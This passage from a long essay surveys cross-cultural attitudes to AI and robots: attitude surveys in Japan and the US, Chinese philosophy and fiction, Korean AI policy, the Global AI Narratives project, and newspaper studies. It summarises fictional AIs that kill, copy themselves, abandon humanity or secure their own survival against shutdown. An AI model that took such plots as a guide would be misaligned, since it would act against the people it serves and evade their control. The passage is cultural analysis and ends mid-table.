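The Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society, even though films such as The Terminator supposedly taught them to fear robots. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese worry about robots' social impact and especially about their emotions, but the averages only partly support this. Japan had the most negative score on emotions, though it differed significantly only from Germany, and its score on social influence was close to the middle. The Japanese were significantly less negative about interacting with robots than the Germans and the Chinese, and did not differ significantly from the Americans and the British. The scores do not divide East from West on any of the measures.

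About half the participants came from online communities of Aibo enthusiasts, who were more positive than the rest. Enthusiasts made up 60% of the Japanese group but only 38% of the German one, which may explain some of the difference between the two countries. The Mexican group had only 21 people, so its result could easily be due to chance.

MacDorman and colleagues wrote to random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, rather than recruiting from fan clubs, and had 479 American and 237 Japanese participants. They used a questionnaire and the implicit association test, in which people sort pictures and words as fast as they can with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when robots and weapons share a key than when humans and weapons do probably associates weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. Giving a socially acceptable answer on purpose is harder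 on this test than on a questionnaire, but people can pick up an association from their surroundings without believing it.

Because 95% of the Osaka participants were men, the comparison between men is the fairest:

| Measure | Japanese men | American men |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers robots to people (−3 to +3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Feels warm towards robots (−5 to +5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Sees robots as safe (−5 to +5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
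| Implicit: associates robots with pleasant words more than humans | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Implicit: associates robots with weapons more than humans | 0.15 | 0.23 |

In the study by MacDorman and colleagues, Japanese participants gave slightly friendlier answers about robots than Americans did, but both groups clearly preferred people. Their results were indistinguishable on the implicit test with pleasant words. Both groups associated robots with weapons, and the Americans did so more strongly. Someone who believes that stories shape attitudes could attribute that difference to *The Terminator*. MacDorman and colleagues mention another possibility, that a larger share of American robotics funding has gone into defence.

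The study also used an index to measure the men's experiences with robots, including reading and watching things about them. The Japanese men scored 11.8 and the American men scored 7.0. But within each country, people with more of these experiences were only slightly more likely to prefer robots. The correlations were 0.15 in Japan and 0.13 in the United States, so experience accounted for about 2% of the variation in preference. The index combines films with factory visits and laboratory work, so it can't isolate the effect of stories, but the results show no sign of a large one.

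Later studies have mostly reached similar conclusions. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) studied 669 Japanese and Dutch people. The Japanese were more positive when asked directly, but the implicit measure gave no evidence of a difference. *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction* (Kanya, 2024) compared Austria with Japan and did not confirm Japan's reputation as the more robot-friendly country.

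The two kinds of measure may differ because the Japanese have heard that they love robots. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of their own attitude may fall back on this popular account. Alternatively, the implicit tests may miss part of people's real attitudes. Professors and Aibo fans do not represent the general public, and answers about humanoid robots may not apply to chatbots or superintelligence. These studies rule out a large and obvious Japanese love of robots, at least among the people they covered, but they do not rule out a modest one.

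### Chinese philosophy and the fear of AI

The cultural argument about China relies more on philosophy than on comics. Bing Song directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and edited a book on AI by Chinese philosophers. Song argues in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why there has been less panic in China about existential risk from AI.

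The argument starts from the premise that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put humans at the top. In the *I Ching*, the ancient book on which both Confucians and Daoists draw, heaven, earth and humanity form a trinity, and people flourish by following the laws of nature. Buddhism goes further and treats humans as one kind of sentient being among many. In Song's view, people who never thought of humanity as supreme have less to lose if a more capable being comes along. Daoist teaching already has many immortals, and an AI could be one more super-being. Some scholars have begun to think about AIs as companions or friends within an ethical order.

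Song also suggests that people who expect constant change may find an uncertain future with intelligent machines less alarming. The *I Ching* describes a universe in constant flux, Daoists advise people to adapt to circumstances, and Buddhists believe the world we perceive is impermanent.

All three schools also teach self-cultivation, the lifelong effort to become a better person. Many Chinese philosophers conclude that the main problem may be humans rather than the machines they build, and that people who are not ethically responsible will not build a morally sound AI.

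According to Song, many Chinese thinkers worry about manipulation and the loss of autonomy and meaning in life. Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed, because robots that care for old people threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics. Respect for nature can also be a reason to restrain AI, because AI is not a natural development. Di Toro similarly describes an intense Chinese debate about the ethics and risks of AI.

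The argument explains philosophers' attitudes better than the public's. Song concedes that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, so it is hard to attribute the public's calm to the opposite view. Part of the calm that Song describes also comes from a prediction about technology rather than from humility. Many Chinese philosophers do not believe that machines will become more intelligent than people, and plenty of Western sceptics agree.

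The old texts can also support the opposite conclusion. A writer in Big Think objects that Song draws on schools whose early practitioners often criticized machines. The classic example is in the *Zhuangzi*, one of the founding books of Daoism. An old gardener who waters his vegetables by hand learns of a device that would do the work far faster. He refuses it, saying that people who use machines acquire a "machine heart" and lose their simplicity. But Buddhists were among the first to adopt printing, and now have robot monks.

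The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* reports on a workshop where the historian Zhang Baichun proposed that ancient attitudes to machinery could help explain views of AI today. They may, but when a tradition contains both the gardener and the immortals, which one people quote depends on their present purposes.

### Chinese science fiction and the state

Chinese stories about artificial people are very old. In the Daoist book *Liezi*, an inventor presents a king with a performer that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king wants to execute the inventor, who takes it apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue. The king is then full of admiration.

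Modern Chinese science fiction began with a political purpose. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* traces it to Liang Qichao, a reformer who fled to Japan in 1898. His unfinished novel *The Future of New China* imagined the country as a superpower, to lift people's spirits and convince them that science was important. Hopeful stories of this kind come from anxiety that foreigners will have the machines and China will not.

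Later writers have been much less uniform. Some recent stories are gentle. In Fei Dao's *The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales*, a robot travels the world to become a better liar, and in Xia Jia's *Goodnight, Melancholy*, a depressed woman lives with robots that help her recover. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022) uses these two stories to explore how Chinese writers imagine AI. Other stories are bleak. In Hao Jingfang's *Folding Beijing*, a city keeps its poorest residents asleep most of the time because the economy barely needs their labour. In Han Song's *2066: Red Star Over America*, a triumphant China depends on an AI that eventually fails.

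The most popular example, the film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), is also one of the darkest. Tens of millions of Chinese people have watched it. In the film, a space station's computer, MOSS, decides that Earth is lost and prepares to abandon everyone on it. MOSS looks and behaves much like HAL 9000. The 2023 prequel suggests that MOSS also helped cause earlier disasters.

The Chinese state has both suppressed and encouraged science fiction. In 1983, during a campaign against "spiritual pollution", officials attacked the genre and several magazines closed. In 2020, the film authorities issued guidelines to promote science-fiction films that spread Chinese values and a spirit of innovation. Liu Cixin's early novel *China 2185*, in which digital copies of dead people include Mao Zedong, was never officially published but circulates online. The depiction of Mao was probably a bigger obstacle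 to publication than the digital minds. The state-owned China Film Group helped to produce *The Wandering Earth*, which features a murderous computer, so the authorities evidently accept hostile AI in films that are patriotic enough.

Outside fiction, Chinese officials and companies promote their own vision of AI. In *The Fiction of “Socialist AI”*, Li finds from interviews and policy documents that they want AI to catch up with the West technically, while presenting Chinese AI as an alternative to the Western kind. Yi Yang, whose work Schneider and Yu summarise, compared the grand AI manifestos of Chinese internet entrepreneurs with what their employees say. The workers were more concerned with their jobs, and some answered the manifestos with satire. Jiaxi Hou, in the same collection, finds that central and local governments contradict one another in their plans for the metaverse, in which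 AI has a large part. Censorship makes it difficult to know how many people privately agree with the optimistic vision of AI, but it is clearly not the only one.

### South Korea's fear of falling behind

People who make these arguments cite no South Korean counterpart to Astro Boy. *Techno-Fiction*, a thesis on the country's science fiction from 1987 to 1999, describes a small growth in the genre that depended partly on fans who translated foreign works. It is therefore hard to attribute Korean enthusiasm for AI to a long national tradition of friendly robots.

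So Young Kim's chapter on South Korea in Cave and Dihal's book explains the country's approach to AI through developmentalism, the belief that the state should direct industry and technology towards national economic growth. After the Korean War, South Korea was among the poorest countries in the world. From the 1960s the government steered money into steel, ships and electronics, and later into fast internet connections, and the country became rich. In policy discussions, AI has become the next technology on that list. Officials ask how quickly Korea can catch up with the leaders before they ask whether people want the technology or what it might do to them.

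In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul. Lee was a national hero, and the match was shown live on television. Much of the reaction was about industry rather than existential dread, which suggests that stories about machines surpassing humans don't frighten everyone in the same way. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a headline in the *Korea Herald* that Korea "cannot afford to fall behind competitors in AI", and the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* describes the defeat as a call to arms. Within days, the government had promised about 1 trillion won for AI research.

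Jongheon Kim's *Traveling AI‐essentialism and national AI strategies* (2023) compares South Korea with France. Both governments adopted an international way of talking about AI as an inevitable future but adapted it to different national histories. The French linked it to a long-standing worry about American dominance, and the Koreans to what Kim calls technological developmentalism. Kim's *We are So Late as Always, but Not That Much* examines the habit of describing Korea as late, which gives the government a reason to hurry.

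The project has grown since then. Bahk's *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the president's chief policy aide, Kim Yong-beom, called for treating AI as a basic right rather than a luxury. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* describes a plan to give the whole population a free chatbot running on Korean models, starting in December 2026. Politico's *The Country That's Madly in Love With AI* (2026) links the enthusiasm for AI to an ageing society short of young workers and to a government that markets AI as inevitable and essential.

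Not all Koreans accept the government's view of AI. In *The Lee Jae-myung Administration’s Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, Ji-yeon Jang warns that companies expecting advances in AI are already hiring fewer young people. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* questions whether citizens and workers have any real say in a policy that prioritizes speed. IANS's *AI transition to benefit S. Korean economy* (2026) reports a survey in which 66% of South Koreans expected AI to make the economy grow, but only 41% expected it to improve their own quality of life.

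### Religion or policy?

Shinto, Confucianism and Buddhism are many centuries old, so they cannot by themselves explain recent changes such as Korea's rush into AI after the 2016 Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. In Japan, China and Korea, the newer cause was a government that wanted economic growth or feared falling behind.

South Korea is also a problem for the theory that Christianity makes people uneasy about humanlike machines. More than a quarter of its people were Christian at the 2015 census, compared with about 1% in Japan. If the theory were right, Koreans should be noticeably more hesitant about robots than the Japanese, yet Cann and others group the two countries together. The Americans in Bartneck and colleagues' survey don't fit the theory either. They came from the most religious of the rich Western countries but were the least negative about dealing with robots.

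Policy leaves better evidence because budgets, strategies and speeches have dates, and researchers can follow a phrase from a ministry to a newspaper. But this evidence mostly shows the visions that governments promote, which the public may not share. Schneider and Yu conclude that visions of AI in Asia draw on Confucian, Buddhist and animist ideas as well as on struggles over power. These cultural and political explanations are compatible, since governments have to describe their plans in words the public will recognise. Nishimura, for example, could call robots nature's grandchildren because his audience understood the idea.

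Religion may affect what people worry about more than how much they worry. A Confucian scholar might object to a robot nurse because a son should care for his own father, a concern few Western critics would put first. Optimism seems to follow economic strategy and experience more closely than religion. Japan's retrained factory workers, China's effort to catch up and Korea's shortage of young people all give governments reasons to promote AI and at least some citizens reasons to agree, regardless of the films they have seen.

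## Visions of AI in India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America

Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI*, which has chapters on Japan, China and South Korea, came out of a larger search for stories about intelligent machines beyond the English-speaking West. People in India, Africa and Latin America tend to report less worry about AI, which makes these regions important for testing whether stories shape people's fear of it. If they do, these regions' own stories should be more hopeful than Western ones, or people there should see fewer of the dark Western ones.

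### The Global AI Narratives project

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge ran the Global AI Narratives project from 2018 to 2022. Kanta Dihal, who directed the project, explains its origins in the Research Comms Podcast episode *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*. A survey of the British public had convinced the team that a very narrow set of films, chiefly *The Terminator*, *A.I.* and *I, Robot*, shaped people's expectations of AI. The published survey supports this less strongly than Dihal suggests, since very few respondents mentioned fiction unprompted. Dihal also thought that Hollywood's stories travelled abroad with the technology and clashed with older local ideas.

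The money came from the Leverhulme Trust, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind's ethics division. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives* lists a grant of $229,960 from the foundation to collect AI narratives from underrepresented regions and share them with policymakers and the media. DeepMind builds AI and has an interest in public opinion of it, though the resulting book includes an essay that accuses Western technology companies of a new colonialism.

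The project worked mainly through workshops. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives*, the organisers invited science-fiction scholars, artists, AI researchers, philosophers, writers and anthropologists to one- or two-day meetings in different regions. The Cairo workshop, in October 2019, had 15 panel speakers to discuss a region of about 341 million people. Three of the speakers came from Cambridge and four from the American University in Cairo.

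Of the book's 25 chapters, one is about India and deals with a single writer, two are about Africa, and one covers the whole of the Middle East and North Africa. Essays like these can establish that a story exists and explain what it means to people who know it well, but they cannot show how many people know or believe it.

### Polite robots and killer robots in India

The Indian writer in the book is Satyajit Ray, whom foreigners know as a film director and Bengalis also know for his science fiction. In his story "Anukul" (1976), a man named Nikunja hires a robot servant that looks exactly like a human. The agency tells him to say "please" and "thank you" to it, and warns that it will give a lethal electric shock to anyone who hits it. Nikunja and the robot become friends, but when a visiting uncle slaps the robot, it electrocutes him.

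Das (2022), in *Intelligence beyond artificiality*, reads the story as a postcolonial alternative to Western robot fiction. In Das's view, Asimov's three laws express a master's wish for control and fear of revolt, while Ray gives his robot the dignity that colonial rulers denied their subjects. The uncle behaves like one of those rulers, so his death can represent the end of imperialism. This reading explains why manners are so prominent in the story. But the story resembles *R.U.R.* in that a mistreated servant kills, and the contrast with Western fiction looks weaker if the Western robot was an oppressed worker from the start.

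The robot may have killed the uncle to defend its dignity, or it may have found an efficient way to help its employer, Nikunja. *Satyajit Ray's timeless AI conundrum still echoes in today's world* (Biswas) points out that Nikunja had told the robot about his money troubles, and that it had begun to think about a solution. The uncle's death brings Nikunja an inheritance of 1.15 million rupees. A 2017 film version also leaves the motive ambiguous. *Browning the Future* (Diwakar, 2019) describes a scene in which the robot reads the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna tells a warrior to do his duty even if it means killing his relatives. The robot asks how anyone can know who is right when two warriors have the same duty, and Nikunja answers by putting a hand on his heart.

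Ray's other machines are often good company, but they are not safe, because they too do things that nobody designed them to do. In a 1961 story, the robot Bidhushekhar correctly warns its inventor, Professor Shonku, of danger on Mars, but later lies to him about the inhabitants of another planet and runs away. In a 1978 story, the computer Kompu can answer 500 million questions and then develops a mind of its own.

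In southern India, the Tamil novelist Sujatha was more worried about politicians than about machines. Sujatha was the pen name of S. Rangarajan, an engineer who supervised the design of India's electronic voting machine. His 1980s serial *En Iniya Iyanthira* ("My Dear Machine"), which Ganapathy Doré discusses in *Artificial Intelligence in Indian Fiction*, imagines the India of 2021 as a surveillance state. Rebels draw a woman named Nila into a plot to assassinate the president. A robot dog called Zeno, the most trustworthy character in the book, helps her discover that the president is only a hologram, and later warns her that the rebels are deceiving her too. Their leader has the dog dismantled for this, but Zeno has already arranged its own survival.

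Sujatha also worked on the dialogue of *Enthiran*, a Tamil film released abroad as *Robot*, which earned more than any other Indian film of 2010. A scientist builds an android, Chitti, for the Indian Army and teaches it human emotions. Chitti then falls in love with the scientist's girlfriend, and he chops it up with an axe. His former mentor rebuilds it with a red chip that removes its moral restraints, and Chitti kidnaps the woman, kills the mentor and makes hundreds of armed copies of itself. Chitti becomes gentle again when the scientist removes the chip, but a court orders its destruction and it takes itself apart. Years later, a student in a museum asks why the robot was shut down, and its detached head replies that it had started to think.

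*Enthiran* can be read as a story about a dangerous machine or about a dangerous man. Lakkad (2018) treats it as a Frankenstein story whose monster comes out of a laboratory. Confluence's *Science and Scientists* places it in a Tamil tradition in which science is good but greedy or vain scientists misuse it. The red chip fits that tradition, since a human villain has to install it. But the court does not trust Chitti even without the chip, and the film's last line suggests that Chitti's offence was thinking. On either reading, one of India's biggest hits showed an army of robots slaughtering soldiers and policemen, so if Indians are calm about AI, a lack of killer robots in their own cinema cannot be the reason.

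Recent novels raise further worries. Ganapathy Doré mentions *Machinehood* (2021) by S. B. Divya, about an AI takeover of the world, and *The City Inside* by Samit Basu, about companies that profit from watching people.

### Spirits and relatives

In her chapter of Cave and Dihal's book, Rachel Adams draws a model of a non-human mind from outside science fiction: the ogbanje, which in Igbo tradition in Nigeria is a spirit child who is born, dies young and returns to the same mother, sometimes repeatedly. In the usual Western plot, an inventor gives a machine a purpose and then loses control of it. An ogbanje has no inventor or assigned purpose, so no one controlled it in the first place, and its family has to live with a mind that belongs partly to another world.

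The best-known recent treatment of the idea is *Freshwater* (2018), a novel by the Nigerian writer Akwaeke Emezi, in which the spirits inside a young woman narrate most of the book and compete for her body. Van Klinken (2024), in *Transgender, Trans-human, Trans-religious*, reads Emezi's work as a way of theorising about gender and the self, which shows that the idea can cover much more than technology.

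Adams offers the ogbanje, a spirit child, as a different way to think about AI, but it is hardly a comforting figure. It brings its parents repeated grief, and families went to great lengths to make such a child stay. In Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* (1958), a medicine man digs up the buried stone that ties a girl to the spirit world. We would need a survey to know whether many Nigerians see any resemblance between an ogbanje and a chatbot.

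Jason Edward Lewis, a digital media scholar of Hawaiian and Samoan ancestry, wrote the book's chapter on imagining Indigenous AI. His best-known work on the subject is the 2018 essay *Making Kin with the Machines*, written with the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista, the Cree artist Archer Pechawis and the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite. The essay starts from traditions in which people have relatives who are not human, including animals, rivers and stones. A computer is made of metals and minerals from the earth, so it might be a relative too.

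Kinship creates mutual obligations. People who thought of a machine as a relative would have to care where its materials came from and what the mining did to the land, and they could not build it to be a slave. Commercial AI mostly fails this standard. Arista's own chapter is about Indigenous data sovereignty, a community's right to control information about its people and culture. That right needs defending because others are likely to take the information. People can therefore believe that machines could be kin and still distrust the companies that make them.

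### From brass horsemen to checkpoints in the Middle East

*Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek et al., 2021) combines discussions from the Cairo workshop with a literature review. Imaginary machines have a long history in the region. In "The City of Brass", a tale from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a brass horseman shows travellers the way. Real machines existed too. In medieval Baghdad, three brothers known as the Banu Musa wrote a book on how to build nearly a hundred devices, many of which moved by themselves.

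Dihal and colleagues argue that colonialism interrupted this tradition. Europeans came to identify progress with themselves and described the Arab world as backward, and many Arabs came to accept this description, which the researchers call self-Orientalization. The result is the image of a "technology desert" with no inventions or ideas of its own. Gulf governments respond with spectacular projects such as Dubai's Museum of the Future, but Dihal and colleagues think these follow Western ideas of progress. They expect to find hopes that are more local in small companies and online groups of science-fiction fans.

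This history is plausible, but calling an Egyptian start-up's vision authentically local and an Emirati ministry's vision borrowed requires the researchers to decide what counts as local. Many people in the Gulf may sincerely like the skyscrapers in the supposedly borrowed vision.

Religion hardly came up at the workshop, where the only explicit reference to Islam and AI was an unanswered question about whether driverless cars could comply with Islamic law. Speakers were more concerned about inequality and the police. One raised the threat that driverless taxis pose to immigrant drivers in Dubai. The report adds the examples of Israeli forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at the Qalandia checkpoint and the Saudi plan for Neom, a futuristic city run with AI. Abdulraheem al-Huwaiti was killed after he protested against his tribe's eviction from part of the Neom site.

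### Racism and the state in Brazil and Chile

Afrofuturism is art that imagines the future, and often technology, from the point of view of Black people. Edward King's chapter on Brazil presents Brazilian Afrofuturism as resistance to algorithmic racism, the unequal treatment of Black people by automated systems. Adirley Queirós's film *White Out, Black In* (2014) has no AI, but it is a good example of this mood of resistance. It is based on a real 1986 police raid on a dance near Brasília that maimed Black men. In the film, an agent arrives from the future to gather evidence against the Brazilian state, and the survivors prepare a weapon made of sound.

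Chilean writers can draw on a real computer system. In the early 1970s Salvador Allende's socialist government began to build Cybersyn, a network for managing the economy, but the project ended with the military coup of 1973. Jorge Baradit's novel *Synco* (2008) imagines that the coup failed and the network flourished. The outside world admires Chile as the first cybernetic state, but a visiting journalist gradually discovers what lies behind its reputation. Macarena Areco's chapter on Chile is about how such fiction connects technology with people's sense of identity. In these examples from both countries, the state is what is frightening, whether or not it uses a computer.

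### Algorithmic colonization

*Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) gives the most systematic account of this kind of fear. Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who also has a chapter with the same title in Cave and Dihal's book. The paper argues that colonial powers reorganised other societies for their own benefit and presented this as help, and that technology companies can now do something similar without soldiers because they own the software, networks and data on which daily life increasingly depends. These companies decide what counts as a problem and sell the solution, the profits go abroad, and local firms find it harder to develop alternatives.

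One example is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images. The company described this as humanitarian work, but in Birhane's view it had appointed itself the authority on where Africans live. Another example is lending by phone. California-based apps such as Branch and Tala, which operate in Kenya, belong to an industry that judges borrowers by their browsing history, location and other phone data. Birhane argues that such lenders claim to lift people out of poverty but profit from keeping them in debt. She also cites an estimate that Nigeria, one of the continent's more technically advanced countries, imports 90% of its software.

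The differences from the uprising narrative are easiest to see side by side.

| | Uprising narrative | Algorithmic colonization |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A machine that has escaped human control | Companies, mostly foreign, and governments that use their systems |
| Who is harmed | Humanity as a whole | Particular people, above all the poor and minorities |
| When | Usually in the future | Already |
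| Remedy | Defeat the machine, or keep it under control | Legal safeguards, locally made technology and a say for the people affected |

The AI systems Birhane describes cause harm while doing what the people who control them want. Keeping AI under human control would not solve this problem, because the harm comes from the people in control. Cave and Dihal list dominance over others as a hope for AI, but the people being dominated experience it as algorithmic colonization.

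Birhane objects to a business model, not to AI itself or even to AI from the West. She praises a Kenyan researcher's program that detects disease in cassava plants. Someone who agreed with her could therefore tell a pollster that AI does more good than harm and still be angry about how companies use it, and a question about machines escaping control would not measure that anger.

In some of Birhane's own cases, those responsible are not Western, which weakens the colonial comparison. The Kenyan government planned the biometric identity scheme that she fears will exclude minorities. Vumacam, whose cameras in Johannesburg tend to flag Black manual workers as suspicious, is a South African company. Even Safaricom, the Kenyan telephone company whose profits she criticises, was 35% state-owned, although the British company Vodafone held 40%. Her argument works better as an account of how powerful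 people use AI on weak ones than of what the West does to Africa.

It is also a minority view by Birhane's own account. At a large technology conference in Tangier in 2019, she saw people rushing to adopt the latest tools and paying little attention to the few who raised possible harms. She complains that the continent has many "techno-utopians" and few critics. Her essay shows that a well-developed African fear of AI exists, but not that most Africans share it.

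### What happens to Hollywood abroad

American science fiction is familiar in many of these places. Dihal and colleagues report that *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and *Battlestar Galactica* overshadow underfunded local productions in the Arab world. Yasser Bahjatt, a Saudi novelist, thinks such works are why most people picture a robot when they hear of AI. But Arab television has also shown a lot of Japanese animation, including a series about the giant robot Grendizer, so viewers there grew up with both the American and Japanese traditions, which are often contrasted.

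Local film-makers borrow from these imports. The Egyptian television series *Al Nihaya* ("The End") draws on *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *Star Wars* for its story of a cyborg in the Jerusalem of 2120. In the series, the United States has fallen into chaos and Arab states have fought a successful war to liberate the city. *Enthiran* borrows just as openly. According to The Hindu, its star wields a light-sabre and the evil Chitti announces that he has created Terminators. The end of *Enthiran* in turn inspired a sequence for *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, according to Inverse's *Found in Translation*, but the makers cut it for time.

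This evidence makes it harder to defend the simplest version of the claim that stories explain why some cultures fear AI more than others. If people in India and Egypt watch the same films about killer robots as Americans do, and also make their own, the difference in exposure may be small. Americans may still watch more of these films, or see fewer positive portrayals of AI alongside them, but the workshops and essays don't measure viewing habits.

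### Do national categories create stereotypes?

A book with one chapter per country encourages readers to think that people in each country share one vision of AI. Ray wrote in Bengali and Sujatha in Tamil, and many Indians cannot read either language. A discussion in Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, describes the Indian market as divided by caste, religion and at least 17 official languages. In the same discussion, the scholar Bodhisattva Chattopadhyay calls confining Indian writers to Indian issues a "straitjacket".

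Influences and people also cross borders. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ray, Satyajit* notes that Ray based Professor Shonku, the inventor of those supposedly postcolonial robots, on Professor Challenger, a character created by the British writer Arthur Conan Doyle. S. B. Divya was born in India and writes as an American. The heroine of *Freshwater* is half Igbo and half Tamil, and moves to the United States.

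In *How to Explicate Indian Science Fiction?*, Khan argues against treating classical Indian literature as mainly science fiction, and connects the habit with a belief in a golden past. Anyone who finds robots in an ancient epic can go on to claim that Indians have always been at ease with them. Western readers make a similar mistake when they expect Islam to explain what Egyptians think about AI, since the people at the Cairo workshop barely mentioned Islam.

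Even Dihal does this in the podcast interview, where she says that Japan's friendly robots help to explain more positive attitudes there. Questionnaires and implicit tests provide only weak evidence that attitudes in Japan are more positive.

Still, there was good reason for the regional approach, because researchers who read only English had been treating their own films as everybody's. The project introduced them to *Anukul* and the ogbanje. The objection also does not prove that stories are the same everywhere. A fair comparison is still missing. It would have people from several countries score the most popular films about AI from all of those countries. Noessel's count comes closest, but it includes hardly any Indian films.

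## How newspapers in different countries portray AI

Researchers have compared newspaper coverage of AI across countries, although nobody has scored the same films about AI across several countries. Digital archives hold millions of dated articles, so researchers can apply the same test to a paper in Toronto and one in Mumbai.

The premise about news is that English-language coverage stresses catastrophe more than other coverage does. This is easily confused with the weaker claim that English-language coverage is gloomier. A newspaper that constantly reports on deepfakes and job losses is gloomy, but its readers may rarely come across the idea that AI could kill everyone.

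### Turning thousands of articles into numbers

In content analysis, researchers define a set of categories and read each article to decide which apply. Usually at least two people code the same sample separately to check that the definitions are clear enough for them to agree. Human coders can pick up irony and tone, but they are slow and tend to overlook whatever the categories leave out.

In topic modelling, researchers don't have to choose categories in advance. A program groups words that often occur in the same articles, such as "workers", "automation" and "wages", and the researchers then name each group. This works with any number of articles but largely ignores what the writer thinks. An article in which scientists warn of extinction and one in which scientists laugh at the idea contain many of the same words, so the program would probably put both in the same topic.

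Many recent studies instead use a language model to sort articles into categories written by the researchers, and people check a sample of the results. This captures meaning much better than counting words does, but a model that misclassifies a certain kind of article will repeat the error thousands of times. With either method, researchers normally count a front-page report and a short item on page 20 equally, so their results describe what papers print, which may differ from what people read.

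### Caution in North America, hope in China and India

*AI anxiety?* (Wang, Downey and Yang, 2023) used topic modelling to analyse coverage from 2011 to 2022 in nine newspapers from Britain, China and India. It found both utopian and dystopian narratives, and concluded that debates about AI mostly reflect each country's priorities, hopes and fears. The study period ends within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the results describe a time when few readers had used a modern chatbot.

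Wang's later study, *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, shows a clearer contrast between countries. It adds American papers and looks only at generative AI, which produces text and images. British and American papers carried more dystopian narratives, while Chinese and Indian papers carried more utopian ones about technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. The study combines topic modelling with a content analysis based on Cave and Dihal's catalogue of hopes and fears. Under such a scheme, an article about chatbots that spare nurses paperwork would count as a hope for ease, and one about translators losing customers would count as a fear of obsolescence.

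The dystopian articles were mainly about job losses and misinformation, not an AI uprising, so the differences between countries are weaker evidence for the story explanation than they first seem. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* relates these differences to each country's political and economic stakes in the technology. Those stakes cannot fully explain them, because American companies lead the industry and American newspapers were still among the gloomier ones.

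*The Many Morals of AI*, by Piper and Pearman (2026), is the most direct test of whether North American news is unusually cautious about AI. They collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from the same search that were mainly about something else. They then used two language models to state each article's moral, the lesson a reader would take away, in one sentence and a few keywords.

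North American articles about AI were more likely than those from elsewhere to have morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and less likely to have morals about development, prosperity or cooperation. The share of AI articles with a cautionary moral was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America.

Piper and Pearman suspected that North American journalists might simply be negative about everything, so they also had the models classify each article's tone. These are the estimated shares with a negative tone:

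| Region | Articles about AI | Articles about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American newspapers were much more negative about AI than the others, but they were also more negative about other subjects by about the same margin. They covered AI less negatively than other news. When Piper and Pearman compared AI articles with the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North American and other papers shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn.

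Articles that warn about AI usually have a negative tone, so the smaller figure, which holds tone constant, leaves out part of what one wants to measure. At 5.0 points, it is still a fair measure of whether North American journalists single AI out for warnings. The larger figure, 15.1 points, is closer to what readers saw, whatever the journalists' reasons. But if the cause is a general taste for bad news, it makes little sense to blame campaigners against AI, and one would expect such coverage to make Americans gloomier about many things besides AI.

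In North American coverage, Piper and Pearman found the most negative tone in articles about AI and politics, followed by those about media, entertainment and law. Articles about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were more positive. The negative articles were not mainly about robots, and their topics suggest worries about elections, fake videos and copyright rather than a hostile AI like Skynet.

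All 12 news organisations publish in English, which limits the comparison. Most people in China read the news in Chinese, and English-language papers there write largely for foreigners. In India, English-language papers reach a comparatively educated minority. The results therefore compare places of publication and can't show whether news in English differs from news in other languages. The two models also agreed only weakly to moderately on which keywords were most common, though North American papers appeared more cautious with either model.

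### How much of the coverage is about extinction

A cautionary moral can be about anything from cheating in exams to the end of the world. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, come closer to measuring coverage of catastrophe. They used a language model to summarise every AI harm described in a collection of English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then sorted the harms into six categories, including existential risk.

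In North American coverage of AI's harms, existential risk had a share of 6.7%, while societal risks had 50.9%. Existential risk's share of all AI coverage must have been smaller, because about 60% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected mentioned no harm. If English-language news has made people afraid of AI, it has mostly done so through subjects other than existential risk.

The share was higher in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, than in North America. Europe could still fit the claim that Western news dwells on catastrophe, particularly as much of its English-language press is British, but the Middle East does not. Israeli papers may account for some of the Middle Eastern figure.

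*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, gives separate results for six countries over the same period. It uses categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. The table shows the percentage of articles that mentioned each kind of harm, out of those that reported any. One article can count in several columns.

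| Country | Articles | Jobs, inequality and the environment | Deliberate misuse | Safety, failures and limitations | Misinformation |
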